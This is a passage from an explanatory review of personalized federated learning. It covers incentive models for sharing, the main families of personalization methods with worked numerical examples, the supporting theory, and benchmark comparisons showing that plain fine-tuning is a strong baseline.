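Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out the incentive argument mathematically. Imagine several hospitals that each want to estimate how well a procedure works for their own patients. By combining their estimates, they reduce the error that comes from having little data. But each hospital's patients differ, so the combined estimate is also partly about other people's patients. If $M$ participants have $n$ samples each and all use one shared estimate, the expected squared error for each is

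$$\frac{\mu}{Mn} + \sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

Here $\mu$ measures the noise in the samples, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true values vary between participants. As more participants join, the first term falls and the second rises. A participant working alone with $n$ samples has an error of $\mu/n$, so sharing helps only if $n$ is smaller than $\mu/\sigma^2$. Donahue and Kleinberg use $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ in their examples, so the threshold is ten samples. The table shows the errors for three equal participants. In the last column, each participant mixes the shared estimate with its own in the best proportion.

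| Samples each | Alone | One shared estimate | Shared estimate mixed with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

With 25 samples each, participants would have twice the error with a single shared estimate as they would working alone, and the group would break up. Mixing the shared estimate with each participant's own prevents this. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best mixture always includes some of the shared estimate, so no participant gains by leaving to work alone.

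Participants with unequal amounts of data have more trouble agreeing on one estimate. Suppose that two participants have 5 samples each and a third has 25. The large participant would prefer to pair with a small one, which would lower its error from 0.40 to 0.39. But each small participant would have an error of 1.72 in that pair and 1.50 with the other small one, so the two small ones pair up and leave the large one alone. Mixing doesn't always prevent such a split. In another example, three small participants still do very slightly better as their own group than with a large one.

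These exact results apply only to averages and linear regression, and finding the best proportions requires knowing the noise and the variation between participants. Donahue and Kleinberg also stress that they describe incentives without saying what is desirable. A society might prefer similar error rates for everyone, or might require hospitals to cooperate even if some would do better alone.

The argument fits hospitals better than phone users. A group of hospitals can give its model only to members, so a hospital that leaves loses access to it. Avent and colleagues add that organizations may worry about helping competitors who contribute little. A keyboard company, by contrast, sends its model to everyone, including people whose phones never trained it. Any of those phones could adapt the model locally, so users can get a better model without having a clear reason to contribute.

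The company may also lose little if some users stay out. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model without the 7,377 users who did better alone, average accuracy fell from 20.02 to 20.01 percent.

### What drove the turn?

*Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the new field, gave two main reasons for personalization. The first was client drift, and the second was that a single model fits an "average client" and may be wrong for people who write differently, for example because of age, language or culture. Only the second reason calls for several models. The founders' figures on comments and the 2017 sensor experiments support that reason, though neither involved a neural network.

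Besides multi-task learning, researchers could also draw on existing work in meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. One popular meta-learning algorithm, Reptile, is almost the same as FedAvg. Avent and colleagues mention only two differences: Reptile has an adjustable step size on the server, and it assumes that all clients have the same amount of data. Researchers could therefore treat the global model they already had as a starting point for personal ones. Meta-learning researchers also stood to benefit, because they had tested their methods mostly on artificial image tasks, and federated datasets offered more realistic ones.

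This probably helps explain why the papers came so quickly. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* appeared in March 2020, when there was already enough work to review. That survey and *FedPop* (2022), a paper on personalization, together cite five papers on the subject from February 2020 alone, including the one by Yu and colleagues.

The way researchers tested their methods may also have had an influence. Tan and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies on personalization created their own non-IID data, usually by dividing a public collection of images among imaginary clients. Few used the existing datasets divided by real users. A common method was to give each client only some of the classes. This makes personalization look good even though one good model could serve all these clients, because a client that has only two of ten classes can rule out the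 other eight without learning anything new about images.

Separate models matter most when people need different answers to the same input. According to Tan and colleagues, the only methods researchers had tested on such data were those that sort clients into groups. Early studies therefore gave much better evidence that personalized models perform better on artificially divided data than evidence of what real users needed. Researchers later built dedicated benchmarks, such as *pFL-Bench* (2022).

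Publication counts can't show how far researchers shifted from the single model toward personalization, because they don't separate papers on personalization from the rest of the field. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* (2020) found 13 articles on federated learning in 2018, 81 in 2019 and 50 in the first three months of 2020. Two earlier reviews, summarized in *Federated Computing* (2024), counted 25 in 2017 and 280 in 2020. The counts disagree because the reviews searched differently, but all of them show rapid growth, which *Evolving Topics in Federated Learning* (2024) found continued to a peak in 2023. With that growth, the number of papers on personalization would have risen even if their share of the total had stayed the same.

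Researchers' motives are even harder to establish, because the reasons given in their papers may differ from the reasons they started the work. The papers don't show what Google had learned from internal tests, or how much it mattered to researchers that personalization offered new problems they could study with familiar tools. They do show that McMahan, Konečný, Ramage and Peter Richtárik, who wrote the October 2016 paper together, all went on to work on models that differ between users. McMahan helped write the pluralistic proposal, Konečný and Ramage each contributed to a 2019 paper on personalizing federated models, and Richtárik co-wrote one of the February 2020 papers, on mixing global and local models.

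## What took the place of the single model?

Researchers replaced the single global model with several families of methods, which differ mainly in what clients train together and what each client keeps for itself. That choice also determines what the server receives from each client and what a new client can use when it joins.

### Adjusting a copy of the global model

In local fine-tuning, the server trains a global model with FedAvg, and each client then trains it further on its own data and keeps the result. Suppose clients A and B, with means of 2 and 10, start from the global model of 4 and use a step size of 0.1. Each step closes a fifth of the distance to the client's own mean, so after five steps A's copy is at 2.66 and B's is at 8.03.

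Fine-tuning gives the server no further information, because clients send no more updates. A new client receives the finished global model, which it can use before it has any data. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2020) described fine-tuning as the dominant approach to personalization.

It is hard to know when to stop fine-tuning. If both clients continue, they reach their own means, 2 and 10, and nothing of the global model remains. That is fine if those means are reliable, but a client with a dozen examples would mostly be fitting noise. A large model may also lose abilities it had before fine-tuning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, which *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* attributes to Yu and colleagues, is to use the global model as a teacher and train the personal model on the teacher's predictions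 as well as the client's examples.

FedAvg also trains the global model to be good as it is, not to be good after fine-tuning. Meta-learning aims for the second. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, replaced the usual objective with

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F_k\big(w - \alpha \nabla F_k(w)\big)$$

where $n$ is now the number of clients. The expression in the large brackets is the model that client $k$ would have after one step of size $\alpha$ from $w$. Training therefore looks for a starting point from which one step leads to a good model for each client, even if the starting point itself is mediocre.

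The drift example shows the difference. With client A's loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ weighted by 0.75, client B's steeper loss of $2(w-10)^2$ weighted by 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, the best starting point is not the best shared model:

| Starting point | Weighted loss before the step | Weighted loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57 (best shared model) | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| 4.98 (best starting point) | 15.9 | 7.2 |

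One step takes B 40 percent of the way to its own best value but takes A only 10 percent of the way. It is therefore better to start closer to A's best value and leave B farther from its own.

Fallah and colleagues' algorithm, Per-FedAvg, has the same rounds as FedAvg but a more complicated local step:

1. The client computes a gradient on one batch of data and takes a trial step from $w$.
2. It computes a second gradient at the trial point, on a different batch.
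3. It returns to $w$, multiplies the second gradient by $I - \alpha\nabla^2 F_k(w)$ and takes its real step with the result.

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged, and $\nabla^2 F_k(w)$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. In the example, the factor is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so B's gradient counts for less because B can adapt more easily. For Gboard's model of 1.4 million parameters, the full table would have about 2 trillion entries. Tan and colleagues list the computation this requires as the method's drawback, and practical versions approximate the table's effect.

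The server receives updated parameters from each client, as in FedAvg. A new client receives the starting point and must train it for a step or two on its own data to get the best results. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues add in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (2020) that this approach assumes the clients are fairly similar. If the clients form groups that are far apart, there may be no starting point close to all of them.

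### Tying a personal model to the global one

Fine-tuning limits how far a client moves from the global model only by stopping early. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, put the limit into the objective. Each client $k$ has a personal model $v$ and solves

$$\min_{v}\; F_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v - w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best global model. The second term grows as the personal model moves away from the global one, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly. If $\lambda$ is 0, every client trains alone. If $\lambda$ is very large, every client ends up with the global model.

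Suppose the clients' losses are $(v-2)^2$ and $(v-10)^2$, the global model is 4 and $\lambda$ is 2. At each client's best value, the derivative is zero:

$$2(v-2) + 2(v-4) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v = 3, \qquad 2(v-10) + 2(v-4) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v = 7$$

A's loss falls from 4 to 1, and B's from 36 to 9. Ditto's penalty looks like FedProx's, but without it Ditto trains separate local models, whereas FedProx becomes FedAvg and still trains a single model.

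In this example, both clients would have the lowest loss with $\lambda = 0$. The penalty is useful when a client's data is too noisy to trust. Li and colleagues worked out the best $\lambda$ for a simple case in which each client estimates one number. Without attackers, the best $\lambda$ is the variance of the client's own average divided by the variance of the true values between clients. In Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, the variance is 10 for a single sample and 1 for the true values. With those variances, the best $\lambda$ for a hospital with 5 samples is 2, which gives the global estimate two thirds of the weight. For a hospital with 25 samples, it is 0.4, which gives the global estimate 29 percent of the weight.

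In practice, these variances are unknown. In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, each device tested values of 0.1, 1 and 2 and kept the one that worked best on examples it had set aside. Devices with fewer than four such examples used a fixed value. The devices with the least data are therefore the least able to find the right balance, though they need it most.

A round of Ditto adds one step to FedAvg:

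1. The server sends the global model $w$ to the selected devices.
2. Each device trains a copy of it in the usual way.
3. The device separately trains its personal model, with steps of the form $v \leftarrow v - h\big(\nabla F_k(v) + \lambda(v-w)\big)$.
4. It sends the change in the global copy to the server and keeps the personal model.

The server therefore receives exactly what it would in FedAvg, and developers can add Ditto to an existing system without changing how it trains the global model. A new client starts with the global model and can fit a personal one later. The main drawback is the second model, which takes extra memory and training time. The device must also store it until the server selects the device again, which for a phone may never happen. A phone can avoid this storage by fitting its personal model once, after global training finishes. But Li and colleagues found that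 training both models together worked better when malicious clients had corrupted the global model.

In Ditto, the personal models have no influence on the global one. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, use the same penalty but train the global model through the personal models. Their method, pFedMe, solves

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\; \min_{v_k}\Big( F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2 \Big)$$

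for $N$ clients. The global model $w$ is now good only if the personal models tied to it are good. When both clients' loss curves have the same shape, this makes no difference, and pFedMe also arrives at 4, 3 and 7. In the drift example with $\lambda = 2$, the global model settles at 5.2 instead of 6.57. The reason is the same as in meta-learning: B's steep loss pulls its personal model most of the way to 10, so the shared model can be closer to A.

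To train $w$, a client first finds its personal model and then moves its copy of $w$ toward that model. Unlike Per-FedAvg, pFedMe needs no second derivatives, and the client can take any number of steps to find the personal model. But if finding it takes ten gradient computations, each local step requires ten times as much computation as a step of FedAvg. In the published algorithm, every client does this work in every round, although the server averages only a sample of the results. This would be feasible for hospitals but not for millions of phones. Li and colleagues also mention a possible privacy concern, because the updates depend on the personal models.

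### Mixing two models

A client can also mix the parameters of a local and a global model. If A's local model, trained alone, has the value 2 and the global model has the value 4, an equal mixture gives 3. For B, whose local value is 10, it gives 7. Ditto gave the same values with $\lambda = 2$.

Deng and colleagues' version, adaptive personalized federated learning (APFL), trains the local part to work well inside the mixture:

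$$\min_{v}\; F_k\big(\alpha_k v + (1-\alpha_k)\,w^*\big)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the local model's share of the mixture for client $k$. Each client keeps a copy of the global model, a local model and the mixture of the two, and sends only its copy of the global model to the server. A new client receives the global model and can start with that alone.

In theory, the best $\alpha_k$ depends on the error bounds of the global model on this client's data and of the local model. If the global model's bound is three times the local model's, $\alpha_k$ should be 0.75. Clients with plenty of data, or with data unlike other clients', should therefore rely more on their own model. But a client can't measure how unusual its data is without seeing other clients' data, so APFL adjusts $\alpha_k$ by gradient descent during training.

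If the local part can take any value, it can cancel the effect of the global part. With $\alpha_k = 0.5$ and a global model of 4, client A can set $v = 0$ to get a mixture of 2, and client B can set $v = 16$ to get 10. These are the models they would have trained alone. Li and colleagues note that interpolation can collapse in this way unless something else constrains it. Stopping the training early helps, but the client then has to determine when to stop, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

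### Sharing some of the layers

A client that keeps both a full personal model and a full global model needs memory for both. Making only part of the network personal avoids most of the extra memory. The early layers of a neural network usually turn the raw input into useful features, such as edges and shapes in a photo, and the final layers turn those features into an answer. In *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) proposed FedPer, a method that shares the early layers and keeps the final ones private.

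One of their examples was predicting how much a person will like a photo. They used 40,000 photos from Flickr, each rated by five people. Two people can rate the same photo differently, and the data contains nothing about them that a shared model could use to tell them apart. Each person had rated only 160 photos on average, too few to train an image network on that person's ratings alone.

At the start of FedPer, each client randomly initializes its final layers and sends the server its number of training examples. In every round, the client receives the shared layers, trains all the layers together and returns only the shared ones. The server averages these as in FedAvg.

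Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, changed the order of training. Their method, FedRep, solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \min_{h_k} F_k(h_k \circ \phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the shared part, $h_k$ is client $k$'s private part, or head, and $h_k \circ \phi$ means applying the head to the output of the shared part. The client first takes many steps on its head while the shared part stays fixed. It then trains the shared part while the head stays fixed. Because the server never averages the heads, a client can train its own for a long time without causing drift there.

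Suppose the only useful feature of a photo is how colorful it is, and each extra unit of color raises A's rating by one point and lowers B's by one point. The best single linear model for both gives color a weight of zero, so training does not push the model to learn how to measure color. With separate heads, A uses a weight of 1, B uses −1, and both help train the same measurement of color. Collins and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. A single model learns only one combination of the features, based on the average of the weights that suit each client, while separate heads can recover all the features if those weights vary enough between clients.

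They also prove that sharing reduces the data each client needs. If each input has $d$ numbers and there are $n$ clients, each client needs an amount of data proportional to $d/n + \log n$ instead of $d$. With 1,000 numbers per input and 100 clients, that is about 15 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The proof covers only a two-layer linear network, so these figures don't predict how much data a phone would need.

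A new device in FedPer or FedRep receives the shared layers and trains only a small head, which takes far fewer examples than training a whole network. But the device has no usable model until it has trained that head. A person who has just installed a photo app, for example, would get random ratings unless the developer also supplied a standard head.

Developers also have to decide where to divide the network between shared and private layers. *Federated Two Stage Decoupling With Adaptive Personalization Layers* (2023) calls the number of private layers a critical factor. Sometimes the early layers should be private instead of the final ones. If clients' inputs look different but mean the same thing, private early layers could translate them into a common form for shared final layers. Collins and colleagues attribute this arrangement to Liang and colleagues. In *Federated Learning with Partial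 Model Personalization* (2022), Pillutla, Malik and colleagues tried several divisions on predicting words, recognizing speech and identifying landmarks. They conclude in their conference slides of the same title that the best choice depends on how the clients' data differs in each task.

### Small adapters on large models

Few clients can train a whole large language model, let alone keep a second copy of one. But if all clients start with the same pretrained model, each can leave it unchanged and train a small addition, called an adapter. Pillutla and colleagues kept the adapters personal and shared the rest of the network. In more recent work, the large model usually stays fixed, and clients share only adapters or parts of them.

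The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ might have 8 rows. Together they contain 16,384 numbers, compared with about a million in $W_0$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter initially changes nothing.

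In the obvious federated version, clients send both matrices to the server, which averages the $A$s and the $B$s separately. This gives a slightly wrong result, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. Suppose one client has $B=1$ and $A=2$, and another has $B=3$ and $A=4$. Their changes to the model are 2 and 12, which average to 7. But the average $B$ is 2 and the average $A$ is 3, so the server gets 6.

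Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoid this error in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*. In their method, FedSA-LoRA, each client trains both matrices but sends only $A$ to the server. The server averages the $A$ matrices and returns the result, which each client combines with its own $B$. They argue that $A$ contains general knowledge and $B$ contains client-specific knowledge. When three clients fine-tuned a language model separately, their $A$ matrices were more similar than their $B$ matrices, and the $B$ matrices became less similar as the clients' data differed more.

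Their theoretical argument is narrower than this interpretation. They prove that, with $B$ fixed, the best $A$ depends on the change the client needs to make to the model, but not on which inputs the client has. Clients that need different answers to the same input can therefore also need different $A$s. A new client also gets no immediate benefit from the shared $A$, because its own $B$ starts at zero and leaves the pretrained model unchanged until the client trains.

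*FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each client two complete adapters. The client trains the first itself, and the server never overwrites it. The second is the average of the other clients' adapters, which the client uses but doesn't train. A small private mixer sets how much weight each adapter gets for each input, so a client could rely on the averaged adapter for an ordinary question and on its own for a specialized one.

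Bian and colleagues had found that when each of eight clients had a different task, sharing one adapter helped with some tasks and hurt with others. They describe FedALT as a fundamental departure from FedAvg, because clients continue from their own adapters instead of restarting from the average. But the server still collects and averages every client's complete adapter, which is more than it receives in FedSA-LoRA. It also averages the $A$s and $B$s separately, so the combined adapter has the error described above.

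Work from 2026 divides the shared and private parts of the model differently. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) lists the choice of what to share as the first issue in using LoRA this way. In *FedLoVA*, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) divide the adapters by their place in the network. Query matrices help a language model decide which other words are relevant to a given word, and value matrices determine what information it takes from them. Clients train adapters for both but share only those for the value matrices, which settled faster during training. This reduced communication by up to a factor of 7.8 compared with existing methods.

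*FedLAFP* (2026) instead uses two kinds of adapter: ordinary LoRA for the shared part and RandLoRA, which restricts changes less, for the private part. *PFAdapter* (2026) applies a similar division to models that handle both text and images. These methods all assume that some knowledge is general and some is personal, but they differ on where in the adapter each is found. *RBLA+* (2026) points out that most also require clients to use compatible adapter designs. pFedLoRA is an exception to the idea of a common base model, since its clients have different local models and exchange knowledge through a small adapter that they all share.

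### One model for each group

Some differences between clients may be differences between groups of clients. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of people who read news about politics, sports or fashion. Each reader has too little data to train a model alone but could share one with similar readers. However, nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group.

Their iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA) finds the groups and trains the models at the same time. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the server creates that many models. Each round then has four steps:

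1. The server sends all the models to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client tests every model on its own data and chooses the one with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model and returns it with the number of the group it chose.
4. For each group, the server averages the models it received. A model that nobody chose stays as it was.

Suppose four clients with equal amounts of data have means of 2, 3, 9 and 10, and the server starts with models at 1 and 7. The first two clients choose the model at 1, and the other two choose the one at 7. If each client trains until it reaches its own mean, the two groups' averages are 2.5 and 9.5. The clients make the same choices in the next round, so the groups are stable.

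This method can fail if the starting models are poorly chosen. If the models begin at 12 and 30, all four clients choose 12, and the server averages their results to 6. No client will ever choose the other model, which stays at 30, so the clients have trained a single global model after all. For linear models, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee requires each starting model to be within a certain distance of its group's true model, a quarter of the smallest distance between any two groups. Developers can't check this without already knowing the true models. In simulations, the researchers tried ten random starts and counted a trial as successful if at least one worked. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a version that first groups clients by similarity and uses those groups to set up the models.

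The number of groups can also be wrong. If clients have means of 2, 10 and 18 but the server has only two models, two clients must share one. Starting from 1 and 12, the models settle at 2 and 14, which leaves the clients at 10 and 18 with a model four away from each of their means. This is the single model's original problem on a smaller scale. With too many models, similar clients may end up in different groups and lose the benefit of each other's data, or some models may go unused.

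*Your Data, My Model* (2024) tested the first of these mistakes in a simulation by giving IFCA two models for data from five groups. IFCA did much worse than the paper's own method, which doesn't need to be given the number of groups. The two performed about equally when IFCA had the right number of models.

Even the right number of groups doesn't help if people differ gradually. Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on images rotated by fixed angles, which creates very clear groups. They acknowledge that a similar algorithm did less well than several alternatives on handwriting from many people, and suggest that this data has no clear groups. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) mentions a version in which the data on one device can belong to several groups. That could suit someone who types in two languages.

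A new client in IFCA receives every group's model and picks the one that fits its data best. This requires some labeled data but no training. Clients have to report their chosen group to the server, which FedAvg doesn't require. Because each client downloads all the models, the download with ten groups is ten times as large as with a single model.

### What clients still have in common

Nearly all of these methods include the single model as a special case. Ditto approaches it as $\lambda$ grows, and APFL reaches it when the local share is zero. FedPer becomes FedAvg when there are no private layers, and IFCA becomes FedAvg when there is only one group. Arivazhagan and colleagues described FedPer as a method that "expands on the original scope of federated learning", and that description also fits most of the others.

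Pillutla and colleagues wrote the wider goal as a single objective:

$$\min_{u,\,v_1,\dots,v_n}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k\,F_k(u, v_k)$$

Here $u$ stands for the shared parameters, $v_k$ for client $k$'s personal ones and $a_k$ for the client's weight. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2023) notes that removing all the personal parameters gives the original single-model problem, while removing the shared ones gives each client a separate problem. Pillutla and colleagues add that penalties like Ditto's, mixtures and meta-learning also fit this form. Clusters don't fit as neatly, because clients in different groups need not share any parameters. Smith and colleagues' multi-task learning also gives every client its own parameters, connected only through the table of relationships.

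The objective is still a weighted average of the clients' losses, as it was in 2015. Researchers stopped requiring every client to use the same parameters, but most still trained something shared and judged the result by an average.

| Method | Trained together | Kept by the client | Sent to the server | What a new client gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Global model | Adjusted copy | Same as FedAvg | A working model | Overfits small datasets |
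| Per-FedAvg | Starting point | Adjusted copy | Updated starting point | A model to adjust first | Second derivatives are costly |
| Ditto | Global model | Full personal model | Same as FedAvg | A working model | Two models to train and store |
| pFedMe | Global model, through personal ones | Full personal model | Updates that depend on personal models | A reference model to adjust | Much more computation |
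| APFL | Global model | Local model and its share | Global copy only | A working model | Can collapse to local training |
| FedPer, FedRep | Early layers | Final layers | Early layers | Layers without a head | No predictions before local training |
| FedSA-LoRA | Matrix $A$ | Matrix $B$ | Matrix $A$ | Pretrained model and $A$ | No benefit from $A$ before local training |
| FedALT | Average of others' adapters | Own adapter and mixer | Complete own adapter | Pretrained model and others' average | Averaging error in the shared adapter |
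| IFCA | One model per group | Choice of group, also known to the server | Updated model and group number | All models, to pick from | Needs the right number of groups and a good start |

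## Do personalized models serve users better?

A global model makes errors because clients differ, while a model trained on one client's data makes errors because it has too little data. Personalization can help only if it reduces one kind of error more than it increases the other.

### What theory predicts

Suppose a client has to estimate the mean of its own numbers, which have a variance of 16. The server has a global value with no estimation error, and the client's mean differs from it by 3. Using the global value gives a squared error of $3^2 = 9$, however much data the client has. Using the average of the client's own $n$ examples gives an expected squared error of $16/n$, which is 16 with one example and 8 with two. The local estimate is therefore more accurate on average when the client has at least two examples.

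A mixture does better than either. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, worked out the best proportions. If $e_L$ is the expected error of the local estimate, $e_G$ that of the global one and $\alpha$ the weight on the global one, then

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2 e_L + \alpha^2 e_G, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{e_L}{e_L + e_G}$$

With four examples, $e_L$ is 4 and $e_G$ is 9. The best mixture gives the local estimate a weight of 9/13 and has an error of about 2.8.

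| Examples | Global value | Own average | Best mixture | Weight on own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 4.2 | 53% |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 16 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 98% |

Mixing helps most when the two errors are about the same size. Even then, it can at best halve the smaller one.

Donahue and Kleinberg had already shown that some weight on the shared estimate always helps, and Grimberg and colleagues proved it for two estimates under much weaker assumptions. They also showed that the mixture is worse than the local estimate alone if the shared estimate gets more than twice the best weight (8/13 in the case with four examples).

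A real client can easily make this mistake because its true distance from the global value is unknown. Suppose its true mean is 3 above the global value, but its four examples average only 1 above. If it uses 1 as the distance, it will give the global value 80 percent of the weight. Its estimate will then be 2.8 too low, for a squared error of 7.8, whereas its own average would have been 2 too low, for a squared error of 4.

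Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared the two extremes for a wider class of models. Let $m$ clients hold $N$ examples in total, and let $R^2$ be the average squared distance between each client's best parameters and the average of all clients' best parameters. The excess loss is how much worse a client's model does than the best possible model for that client. Ignoring constants, the two methods guarantee an excess loss of at most

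$$\text{FedAvg: } \frac{1}{N} + R^2, \qquad \text{training alone: } \frac{m}{N}$$

If every client has $n$ examples, $m/N$ is $1/n$. FedAvg is minimax optimal when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and having each client train alone is minimax optimal when $R^2$ is above it. Minimax optimal means that no other algorithm can improve on the worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. With 100 examples per client, the threshold is an $R^2$ of about 0.01.

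The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and smooth and curves upward everywhere, which is true of some logistic regressions but not of neural networks. It also assumes that clients have similar amounts of data. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it does not rule out gains of the size shown in the table above, where mixing never cuts the better extreme's error by more than half. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

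The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), calls the result an "approximate alternative" and adds that FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning is also minimax optimal under some further conditions. In this setting, a more elaborate method can beat the best simple one only by a constant factor, and experiments are needed to show how large that factor is. Communication also matters, since a device that trains alone needs none. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between accuracy and communication for methods that train global and local models together.

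### A test on people's phones

Google tested fine-tuning on real users' text. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, sent phones the keyboard's global next-word model. Each phone then did the following:

1. It set aside the most recent 20 percent of its stored text for testing.
2. It measured the global model's accuracy on that test text.
3. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on the older 80 percent.
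4. It measured the copy's accuracy on the test text and reported the results to the server, without the text.

Several hundred thousand phones reported results. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6 to 19.0 percent, or about one more correct prediction in every 42 words. Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points for 47 percent of users. The other 53 percent gained less or lost accuracy, and the paper gives no figure for how many lost accuracy.

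The results depended heavily on the settings. One of the nine listed combinations lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. With small batches and a high learning rate, a large share of users got a worse model.

Personalization helped more for users with more text and for users the global model had served badly. Both results fit the theory, because users with more text have a smaller local error, and users the global model served badly have a larger global error.

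This evidence is unusually realistic because the phones tested each model on text its owner typed later. However, the keyboard did not show anyone the personalized predictions, so the study measured accuracy but not whether people typed faster or liked the suggestions. It also tested only fine-tuning.

### Plain fine-tuning against elaborate methods

*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on data from real people or organizations. For the cross-device setting, it used handwriting from 3,400 writers, posts by 380,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, photographs of landmarks from 1,262 contributors, and text from TED talks in English and Spanish from 4,184 clients. The test clients had taken no part in training. Each used half of its examples to personalize a model and the other half to test it.

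| Average accuracy per client | Handwriting | Stack Overflow | Landmarks | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 59.4% | 6.2% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Global model | 84.4% | 26.9% | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| Global model, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 28.2% | 77.3% | 16.2% |
| One model per group (IFCA) | 89.7% | 27.3% | 57.3% | 16.3% |
| Global model mixed with the client's most similar examples | 87.6% | 27.5% | 73.5% | 16.2% |
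| *Clients made worse by fine-tuning* | *5.2%* | *14%* | *5.6%* | *40%* |

Fine-tuning did best on three of the four datasets and was within 0.1 points of the best on the fourth. Its gains were large for images and small for text. The 21-point gain on landmarks is probably so large because each contributor photographs only a few places, and a personal model can quickly learn which ones.

The group models divided clients less than their name suggests. With two groups, the larger one contained 92 percent of clients in the landmark dataset and 85 percent in the Stack Overflow dataset. Wu and colleagues also trained two ordinary global models separately and let each client pick the better one. This worked about as well as the group models on three of the four datasets. In the TED talks, the groups did separate English from Spanish, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

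Models trained only on a client's own data did very poorly for phone-like clients but not for organizations. On data from 23 roadside sensors, these local models reached 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 percent for the global model. Fine-tuning the global model for each client reached 93.9 percent and Ditto, another personalization method, reached 93.8 percent, so both improved on local training by at most 0.2 percentage points. Local models also beat the global model on data from 139 London schools.

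On brain images divided among nine clients, however, the global model had a lower error than models trained alone (0.0141 against 0.0177), and fine-tuning lowered it to 0.0124. These clients had about 5,400 examples each, while the schools had about 110. The number of examples doesn't by itself determine which approach has the lower error, because an image network needs far more data than the linear regression the schools used.

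The other large comparison of 2022, *pFL-Bench*, covers more than 20 methods and combinations of methods. The researchers tested both the clients that took part in training and the fifth they had held out. The table shows accuracy on handwriting from 200 writers and on classifying the sentiment of film reviews across 50 clients.

| | Handwriting, took part | Handwriting, new clients | Reviews, took part | Reviews, new clients |
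|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 68.7% | – | 60.8% | – |
| Global model | 84.0% | 82.0% | 74.9% | 80.2% |
| Global model, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 84.9% | 74.1% | 83.3% |
| pFedMe | 87.5% | 82.8% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Ditto | 88.4% | 2.2% | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| One model per group | 83.8% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 61.3% |

No method was best in every case. Ditto beat plain fine-tuning by two points for the writers who took part, but on the reviews it was less accurate than clients training alone. Fine-tuning was the best of these methods for new clients on both tasks, and adding it to the other methods improved most of them. The elaborate methods usually needed much more computing and communication than FedAvg.

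Both benchmarks therefore support fine-tuning as the baseline for comparing other methods. A developer who knows the clients in advance and can test several methods may gain a point or two from a more complicated one. The benchmarks conflict over group models, which did almost as well as fine-tuning on handwriting in *Motley* but no better than a single global model in *pFL-Bench*. Wu and colleagues had found that all clients soon chose the same group if the group models started from random parameters, so they initialized them from partly trained global models. A difference in initialization could explain the conflict, although the two tests also differed in the number of writers and the network used.

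### The clients who lose

Personalized models can be more accurate on average but worse for many clients. On Stack Overflow, fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered accuracy for 14 percent of clients. Among the London schools, average error fell, but a third of the schools got a worse model.

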